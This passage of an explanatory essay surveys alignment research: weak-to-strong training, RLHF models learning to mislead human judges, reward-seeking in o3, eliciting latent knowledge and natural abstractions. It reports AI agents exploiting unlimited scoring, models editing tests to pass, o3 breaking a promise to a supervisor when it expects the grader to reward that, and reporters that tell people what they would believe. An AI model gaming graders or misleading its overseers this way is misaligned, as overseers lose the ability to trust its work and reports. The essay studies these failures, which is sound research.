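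The researchers tested two of the best methods on new tasks, retuning only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best one had a PGR of 0.94 at judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, about double the best result from methods that people had tuned. The other reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain in the full account of the study that this second method relies heavily on the student's answers before finetuning, which were much less accurate on code than on math. The method shares the main weakness of the confidence loss.

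The same weakness limited the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, which had only slight preferences of its own. If the student gives A a 52% chance, its prior odds are close to 1, so the supervisor's label almost entirely determines the result, even when the label is wrong.

These transfer results are a better guide to the methods' value than the 0.97 score. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test questions. Some trained with many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Even after the detected cheating was disqualified, the search depended throughout on PGR scores, which require true labels.

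### Why human errors may be easier to copy

All of these supervisors were small models, and Burns and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over to human supervisors. A model trained on human writing has had much practice predicting what people think and say, while the students in these experiments had no comparable practice predicting a small language model's mistakes. The researchers call this difference "imitation saliency" and think it may have made their results look too good.

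In the earlier Bayesian example, the intended concept stopped being the most probable much sooner when the student could predict its supervisor's errors well. Larger students have been found to copy fewer errors, but this trend might reverse because larger models are better at predicting people. One check Burns and colleagues suggest is to have third graders supervise the strongest models available.

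Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, though they studied RLHF rather than weak-to-strong finetuning. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with rewards that imitated human judgment. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

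| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, the judges' error rate rose above the 50% expected from guessing. Reduced effort didn't cause this, since the judges used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

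The programming reward shows why this happened. People often checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. Labels like these fit "would pass a quick check" better than "is correct", and the model learned to write programs that would pass a quick check. Its wrong programs could pass every test the judges wrote, though it had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program was more convincing than the earlier model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

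When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less. The human-like rewards therefore caused the problem, not the training method. The study doesn't show that the models knew the right answers and withheld them, as a student would if it copied its supervisor's errors against its own knowledge. A probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately sabotaged code in another model did little better than chance here. Either these models had no usable representation of their errors or the probe missed it. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever earns a high reward, so the experiment gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise as well as the third.

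### Random and shared errors in human labels

Some human errors are idiosyncratic, and a student should be able to average those out. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on part of a set of human preferences and had it label the rest. Larger models trained on only the 30% of these labels about which the small model was most confident did better than those trained on human labels for all the examples it had labeled.

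Their full method keeps every label and weights it by

C = 2·(σ(r₁ − r₂) − 0.5)

where r₁ and r₂ are the small model's scores for the better and worse reply. A lead of 2 points gives a label a weight of 0.76, and a lead of 0.2 gives it only 0.10. With human labels for just 20% of the data, this beat ordinary training on all the human labels.

The small model seems to filter out the quirks of a particular rater on a particular day, because it can learn only what the human raters have in common. Its most confident labels are the ones where the common pattern is clearest. In the SciQ experiment, students similarly removed the random flips from their supervisor's labels. But the small model would also learn a bias that most raters shared, and might reproduce it with high confidence. The study might not detect such a bias, because it scored the trained models with another reward model, which could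 share it.

Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar filter. Training only on the supervisor's most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

A student that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answer. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work on spurious cues, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Models finetuned on biased labels gave very biased answers, yet a linear probe could still recover the intended concept from their activations. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' own finding that probes trained on true labels became more accurate after the model was finetuned on weak labels.

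### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers now train many models against an automated grader, a program or another model that scores each output. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. To separate the two, they changed what a model believed about its grader:

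1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one thing and someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They finetuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents had to contrast the two preferences. In early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

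If R₁ is how often a model does something when it believes the grader rewards it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards the alternative, the measure is

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party but often failed for the model trained to please users.

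They then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The documents mostly concerned trivial coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how much the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little over the run. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

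In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading the documents that gave it these beliefs, the late version already broke the promise about as often as it did in the first case, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it more honest.

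The evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and finetuning on invented documents may have had side effects. But two other models show a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained them on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On a short set of Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader much more than the original did. The average difference in behavior rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

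Reward-seeking is a form of supervisor imitation, with the grader as the supervisor. Developers usually deal with a rival concept by adding training examples where that concept gives the wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader scores well on the new examples too. Where the grader is wrong, training favors the reward-seeker over a model that does what its developers intend.

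If o3 is typical, long reinforcement learning makes the rival concept, "what the grader rewards", more influential. Burns and colleagues started from base models, which had never been trained against a grader. If a developer instead applies weak labels to a model that has been trained for months to satisfy a grader, the labels may elicit this concept more readily than the intended task. The model may still fully understand what its developers want. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke its promise.

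## Eliciting latent knowledge: the honest answer and the expected answer

The late version of o3 seemed to know what its developers wanted, but it did what it expected the grader to reward. A model that answers questions could fail in the same way by giving the answer its trainers expect even when it has worked out that this answer is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* two years before the weak-to-strong experiments. They looked for a training method that would prevent it regardless of how the model worked inside. Researchers usually call the problem ELK.

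### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many devices for stopping a robbery, and an AI system operates the devices because people don't know how to use them well. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would approve of.

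People can't follow most of these sequences, so they judge them by the video. A video of the diamond on its pedestal might mean that the diamond is safe, or that a thief has left a fake or put up a screen showing a picture of the room. The search would accept the sequence in any of these cases. Extra cameras might help for a while, but a capable enough system could find sequences that fool all of them.

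To predict what the camera shows after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

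The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is easy to spot, and people label what happened. Developers then hope the reporter stays honest when a more capable AI makes plans that people can't follow. Weak-to-strong training has much the same structure, except that many of its labels are wrong.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

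To show how this training could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others and probabilities describing each dependence. Someone who knows the values of a few variables can use the net to infer how likely each value of the others is. Real neural networks are messier, but a method that works for any model has to work in this simple case too.

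The predictor's variables may not match people's. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, giving what is at that point. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A reporter could fill in the person's variables in either of two ways:

- **direct translator:** T(z)
- **human simulator:** I(v(z), a)

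Here z is the state of the predictor's variables, and T converts it into human terms, for instance by checking every point for the diamond and returning the region that contains it. The human simulator uses only the video the predictor expects, v(z), and the actions, a, and applies I, the inference a person would make from them. Its answer is therefore what the person *would* believe, while the direct translator reports what they *should* believe.

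| Case | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training: a thief hides the theft with a crude picture, which the labeler spots | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training: a thief leaves a fake, which the labeler misses | Safe | Gone | Safe |
| After training: a theft that nobody could detect from the video | None | Gone | Safe |

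If the labels are flawless, the training data contains only cases like the first three, and both reporters fit it perfectly. A single labeling mistake like the one about the fake makes the human simulator fit better, because it reproduces the mistake. If developers ended up with the human simulator, the search would again favor plans that fool people.

Christiano and colleagues think developers could probably deal with the labeling mistakes. They could penalize only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, have an AI critic point out ways a label might be wrong, leave out cases where the labeler remains unsure, and recheck the few labels that affect training most. If 10,000 labels were enough and one label in 100,000 was wrong, the whole set would have about a 90% chance of being correct. But the weak labels Burns and colleagues used were often only 60% to 80% accurate, so their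 students needed a much stronger initial tendency toward the truth.

### Better training data

The rest of the ELK report works like a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, but the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong about something people understand, and the model's latent knowledge must include the right answer. A dispute over whether a chair is still the same chair after someone replaces its parts would not count.

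The builder might first look for labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the video, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all 100 would fit every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

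AI assistants could teach people that physics so that people could label more cases. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, people's understanding would always fall short of the knowledge in the best predictor trained with the same compute.

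A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. People would adopt the new model and use it to label the data. But the model that predicts best might have no variable for the diamond.

### When the model divides up the world differently

Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things and categories a model uses to describe the world. A predictor might represent only atoms where people think of solid objects. Or it might forecast a society's future from large-scale patterns in how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the model's variables don't correspond to anything people would recognize as a concept.

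A mismatch between the predictor's variables and people's makes translation harder. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions become more complex as the mismatch grows. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, so its complexity depends only on people. Training that penalizes complexity would favor honesty if the translator were the simpler reporter, as one might expect, but a large enough mismatch could make it the more complex one.

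They give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how the objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern takes one bit per cell and the rules always take about 10,000 bits. The simulator is then simpler than the translator once the objects contain more than about 10,000 cells in total.

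This example is artificial, and the evidence from language models is more encouraging. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. If such a probe can separate true statements from false ones, translation is about as simple as it could be for those statements. But a direction that tracks what people would say might be just as simple. The probes that worked on easy facts also often failed on statements that took several steps to judge.

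### Penalties on computation and inconsistency

The builder could also penalize the time a reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to infer a person's whole picture of the scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the predictor is so large that looking up the answer takes longer than simulating a person. It might work if the training questions required very hard human inferences, and Christiano and colleagues leave this approach open as a direction for research.

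Another version penalizes a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes that a theft has happened before it computes what the video will show, so an honest reporter could answer earlier. But a thief might first make the camera show the diamond forever, then steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, a reporter could infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter trained to finish quickly could answer "safe" at that point.

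Developers might also detect a human simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. Suppose that some harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and that, independently, the vault stops the thief 1% of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half the cases. People don't know that the action causes tampering, so each time the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and a successful defense about equally likely. A human simulator would report each about 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time. If its reports of the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. This negative correlation comes from the way people explain what they see, and developers could penalize it.

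A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. To do so with little computation, it would need a rough model of the world that was better than people's but much smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample is far from conclusive, and they think some consistency test may still give honest answers a large advantage.

### What the prize entries added

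In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One group of entries considered two situations with the same predicted video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions, has to give the same answer in both because a person would see nothing suspicious in either. The direct translator gives different answers. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

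The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the stories that a person watching the video would consider possible, using the predictor's state as its source of random numbers. On the training questions, people are sure what happened, so there is only one story to pick and the reporter fits the labels. On harder questions, its answers vary a great deal but give no information about the diamond.

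Other entries required answers that would help a second AI system, which random answers wouldn't do. But a reporter could use its answers as a code. If people don't know what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can say anything about it, and the second system can learn to read these answers as information about something else. ARC considered this counterexample harder to construct and awarded prizes to the proposals that it could defeat only this way.

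A proposal by Sam Marks would penalize sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief puts up a false picture in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames of the video. The situation has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe". The penalty would expose the human simulator if similar situations always had similar internal states in the predictor. They might not, because a predictor could store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

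Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. That is a fair assumption when the aim is a guarantee, and it means no proposal so far provides one. But the counterexamples provide little evidence about how often training would produce a human simulator.

### Whether truth has few rivals

Collin Burns gave a more hopeful argument in December 2022, soon after introducing CCS. He was willing to rely on how real networks happen to work, without asking for a method that succeeds in every conceivable case. His argument has four steps:

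1. A model that knows more than people will represent whether a statement is actually true, or developers can easily get it to.
2. It will consistently represent only a few other features that behave like truth, such as what a person would say.
3. A method like CCS can find all of them.
4. A few further tests, which need no labels, can pick out the model's own belief.

For the first step, Burns imagines a prompt full of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A model that knew the answers should continue the pattern, and representing whether each answer is true would help it do so. He put the chance that this step holds at about 75–80%, including cases where developers have to adjust the prompt or the training. But he suspected that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a person would call true, so experiments on them can't directly confirm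 this step. A model's knowledge might also have no connection to language, as with a program that plays Go better than any person but has never been trained on text about the game.

The second step matters because it leaves few features to choose among. Choosing among 8 features takes 3 bits of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes 10. Burns expected to need between 1 and 3 bits. He argued that a model might often represent what people in general would say, but would have little reason to represent what Bill Gates would say unless the prompt mentioned him. Farquhar and colleagues think there are far too many such features to list.

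One reader's reply to Burns shows how many directions could pass the consistency test. Suppose a model stores d facts along d separate axes, with a true statement at +1 on its axis and its negation at −1. Any direction made by choosing +1 or −1 for each axis gives every statement and its negation opposite scores, so it passes the test. There are 2^d such directions, or about 10^30 for 100 facts. Labels for 90 of the facts would settle 90 of the choices and leave 1,024 directions that disagree about the other 10, which might be the facts people can't check. Real networks don't store facts so separately, and the truth directions that transfer between subjects are evidence that facts share axes. But a model could plausibly store some groups of facts separately, such as those that only one political party accepts.

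The experiments described earlier are evidence against the third step, at least for CCS, which found negation on some data and a character's opinion on other data. Burns suggested repeating the search for features unrelated to those already found. This might eventually find the one for truth, but nobody would know when the list of features was complete.

The last step, separating the model's belief from human opinion, has a more basic weakness. Burns would look at questions that people can't answer, where he expected the feature for human opinion to be close to 50% and the model's belief to be close to 0% or 100%. This works when people know that they don't know the answer. In the SmartVault, a person who has just watched a convincing video is sure that the diamond is safe, so both features would be close to 0% or 100% and the test couldn't be used to distinguish them. The same would happen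 with any common misconception.

Burns also considered a model that represents what a deceptive AI would say. Because lying takes deliberate effort, he hoped that this representation would contain signs of when the AI was lying, and that researchers could use them to distinguish the representation from the model's belief. He acknowledged that his proposal as it stood would not be safe to optimize against, so even if all four steps worked, the fifth premise of the weak-to-strong argument would still need separate support.

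### A bet on what training finds first

Weak-to-strong training still carries the risk that Christiano and colleagues wanted to eliminate. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would turn out honest, because translating the predictor's knowledge may be the most natural way to answer, but they had no argument that this would always happen. Burns and colleagues measured how often something like it happens, using labels flawed enough that training favors imitating the labeler.

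In the earlier Bayesian example, the outcome depended on H, the truth's head start over its rival, and on how much the rival gained from each label. The ELK report is largely a search for something that would make H positive in every possible model. Weak-to-strong training needs H to be large enough only in the models that developers build, but it must stop before the rival's gains from the labels cancel H.

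Language models may be an especially hard case, because a network that has learned to predict human writing already contains much of what a human simulator needs. An estimate of H has to account for the possibility that a reporter could reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. Christiano and colleagues knew of this possibility but set it aside because their counterexamples worked without it.

A good score also doesn't show which kind of reporter the training has produced. Some prize entries proposed training on the judgments of increasingly careful people, hoping that the reporter would go on to learn the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could instead learn to simulate a person slightly more careful than any in the data. A weak-to-strong student might do the same. It would then outperform its supervisor and have a high PGR, but still be wrong wherever the more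 careful person would be fooled.

Many machine learning researchers hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because a small update preserves honesty and a switch to dishonesty would take a larger one. Several prize entries used this idea, training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. According to the Alignment Research Center, this could fail if a predictor developed an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then have to learn to translate the new part from scratch, and simulating a person might be easier to learn. A predictor could develop such a representation during long reinforcement learning after pretraining, for example.

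### Experiments on hidden knowledge

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues turned a version of the SmartVault problem into a benchmark for language models. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred, but something may have tampered with the measurements. They trained a model to predict the measurements. The task was then to tell real successes from tampering when every measurement was positive. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but left clear room for improvement.

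Probes did well on the quirky models, but in Cooney's 2026 tests, detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to lie. A method that works on one kind of trained falsehood may therefore not work on another.

Training without labels has come closest to practical use. Wen and colleagues report that their method turned the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5 into a chat assistant that outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. Training without human labels removes one reason for a model to simulate the labelers, but human opinion can still be the easiest consistent answer for a pretrained model to produce. None of these tasks required a model to choose between what it knew and what a fooled observer would believe. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to failures that a benchmark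 can measure.

### What ARC's researchers now think

In 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It had turned to explaining why a network produces its outputs.

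Labels can't distinguish the two reporters, because both give the same answers to every question people can check. An explanation of those answers could, because the reporters give them for different reasons. One outputs "safe" because the predictor represents a diamond on the pedestal, and the other because it represents a video that would convince a person. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. Researchers would explain why the diamond appears on camera in ordinary cases, then flag any new case where it appears for another reason.

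This plan has also stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it as mostly set aside because nobody has managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on a more basic task, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights, with less computation and without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It can already do this for simple networks with typical random weights. Training adds structure that such a calculation would miss, so ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms.

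Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By this he means that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. He thinks developers may well apply the methods too poorly, even if they could work in principle. He particularly worries that penalizing bad behavior may only teach a model to avoid the penalty, much as training on human labels may only teach a reporter to say what people believe.

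Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In a reply to a reader, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. A complete explanation would still leave developers to specify what they want. Christiano distinguishes an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user *think* the world is good. He calls telling the two apart a real technical problem, and he considers what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

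## Natural abstractions: would a stronger model share human concepts?

An honest reporter would be much easier to train if the model already used the same concepts as people. The ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues feared would hardly arise. The first and fourth premises of the weak-to-strong argument would also be more likely to hold, because the model would have the intended concept and extend it to new cases roughly as people would. Most of the evidence so far comes from models that learned from human writing and whose answers people could check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect shared concepts in more capable models too. Burns and colleagues mention his idea that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit.

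### A world that summarizes well

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, one needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth generalizes from examples like this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where he makes three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
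- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

The first claim relies on noise and chaos. If balls bounce around in a box, slight uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can predict where a particular ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use them to make predictions. A learner with limited memory has good reason to track those few quantities and ignore the rest.

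*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) points out that the hypothesis also needs the summaries to be distinct from one another. A gear has a rotational speed and a temperature, and a learner could in principle track any weighted sum of the two. If different learners tracked different sums, each would find the others' concepts awkward to use.

### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent Λ over the parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, by two conditions:

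- **Mediation:** the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and splits the flips into two batches of 1,000. If the first batch contains 700 heads, an observer should expect about 700 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But if the observer knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch gives no further information about the second, so the bias meets the first condition exactly.

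The bias meets the second condition approximately. If the bias is 70%, an estimate from one batch has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the two batches will usually give estimates within 4 points of each other. Rounding to the nearest 10% would make the estimates agree more often, but the rounded value would explain slightly less of the connection between the batches. Most interesting concepts involve a similar compromise between the two conditions, and the theorems allow for some error in both.

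Temperature is a similar case. Any reasonably large piece of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one piece reveal almost nothing about a distant piece. But many systems have no natural latent, even approximately.

### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two ideal Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Their theorem requires that:

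1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts.
2. They agree on how to divide the observations into parts.
3. Each one's latent fully explains the connection between the parts, which is the mediation condition.

Under these conditions, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent is natural. If she can work out her latent from either part alone, the parts must share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain hers. Conversely, Bob could use the whole first part as his latent, or the whole second part, since either would satisfy mediation. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be recoverable from each part separately.

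In the coin example, suppose Bob's latent is the exact bias and Alice's concept is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch usually reveals this too, except when the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's concept, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem's error bound is twice this, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that Bob's latent determines Alice's concept to within about 0.12 bits. That is roughly the uncertainty of someone who is 98% sure of a yes-or-no answer. Alice's concept doesn't satisfy mediation here, but this half of the argument only requires it to satisfy redundancy.

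If Alice is a person and Bob is a more capable model, the theorem supports the first premise. However strange the model's variables look, they would determine any human concept that is a natural latent. The condition about predictions limits this result, because a more capable model will predict some things differently. Alice's and Bob's predictions have to match only for the parts in question, so the theorem could cover "tree" even for a model with far more knowledge of physics than people have. It does not cover cases where the model's predictions differ from people's, which are the cases where people most need the model's help. In the SmartVault, for instance, the predictor and the people watching the video would make different predictions about what a search of the vault would find.

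### What the theorem leaves out

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique before this theorem appeared, but some of it still applies. They object that the results cover what information a variable contains but not how hard that information is to extract. A cryptographic function can scramble a message so that nobody can recover it in practice, even though the scrambled version still contains all the information. A model's variables could likewise determine a human concept without making it practical to extract. A linear probe, or finetuning on a limited number of labels, needs the concept in a much simpler form. Wentworth replied that he agreed completely and had been working mainly on this problem, which the 2025 theorem doesn't solve.

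The definitions also depend on how the system is divided into parts. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If the parts are the two positions, either one is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists could also describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, and then only the center of mass determines the side. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which strongly favors dividing the world into local pieces. One of the critics remained skeptical because a center of mass is also a reasonable variable. Temperature raises a related problem, since deriving it from the motion of atoms requires choosing which details to lump together. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on the parts.

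The theory has improved on a third point. Earlier results described what remains predictable at infinite distance, but most useful concepts matter only at some scale. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and later said the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The newer theorem applies to finite systems and approximate latents.

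None of these results proves that real learners will converge on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend to keep only the information the two parts share. Chan and colleagues recommend using experiments and examples to judge whether this happens, and noted in 2023 that Wentworth's project had not yet produced a major empirical test.

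### Alignment by default

Wentworth had applied the idea to human values three years earlier, in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins with a simulation of every molecule in some group of people. It would predict everything they do, so in one sense it would contain their values. But to learn those values from the simulation, someone would first have to work out which patterns of molecules correspond to them. So a model that predicts well must contain the information somewhere, but the information may be hard to find.

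Neural networks trained to predict their data seem to represent many things simply. In some image models, a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons corresponds to trees, even though trees, like human values, are a messy product of evolution. Wentworth expected people's values to be part of a natural concept of people, much as branching patterns are part of the concept of trees. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a simple way. He later explained that this figure was for the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, and that he was less certain about the values themselves.

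The second step closely resembles weak-to-strong training. Developers train the system on labels that imperfectly reflect what people want, and hope that it will predict those labels using its existing representation of human values. For this to work, the labels have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced them, because a system that learned this could fit the data better by predicting the labeling process. Wentworth acknowledged that such a "window may not even exist".

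In the earlier Bayesian example, this window opens when there are enough labels to rule out unrelated concepts and closes after about H/g labels, when imitation has overcome the intended concept's head start.

Wentworth gave the second step a 10–20% chance of success if the first succeeded, so the chance of both succeeding would be about 7–14%. His own overall estimate was 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would try many training objectives and keep the ones that seemed to work, which would select for systems that *look* as if they do what people want.

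A reader argued that a system that predicts people well should also have concepts of what people *say* about their values, probably one for each of several groups, and that labels based on what people say will match those concepts better than they match the concept of people's actual values. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was right. Convergence on human concepts would make the first premise more likely to be true, but it would also make the model more likely to have these competing concepts.

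### The pointers problem

Part of the difficulty is that people care about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees and other people, not about what they see or the states of particles. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of humans' latent variables. The pointers problem is how to connect these variables to something in an AI system's model, so that the system acts on what people care about.

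Human feedback does this badly, because people can rank possible outcomes only by what they know about them. That knowledge can leave out another person's experience of happiness or beings that nobody knows exist, to use the examples in *The Pointers Problem Distilled*. A system trained on people's rankings would learn to optimize for their estimates of how good outcomes are, so suffering they couldn't see would not count. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* explains that even a perfect model of human judgment would lead the system to choose options that look good to people but may not be good.

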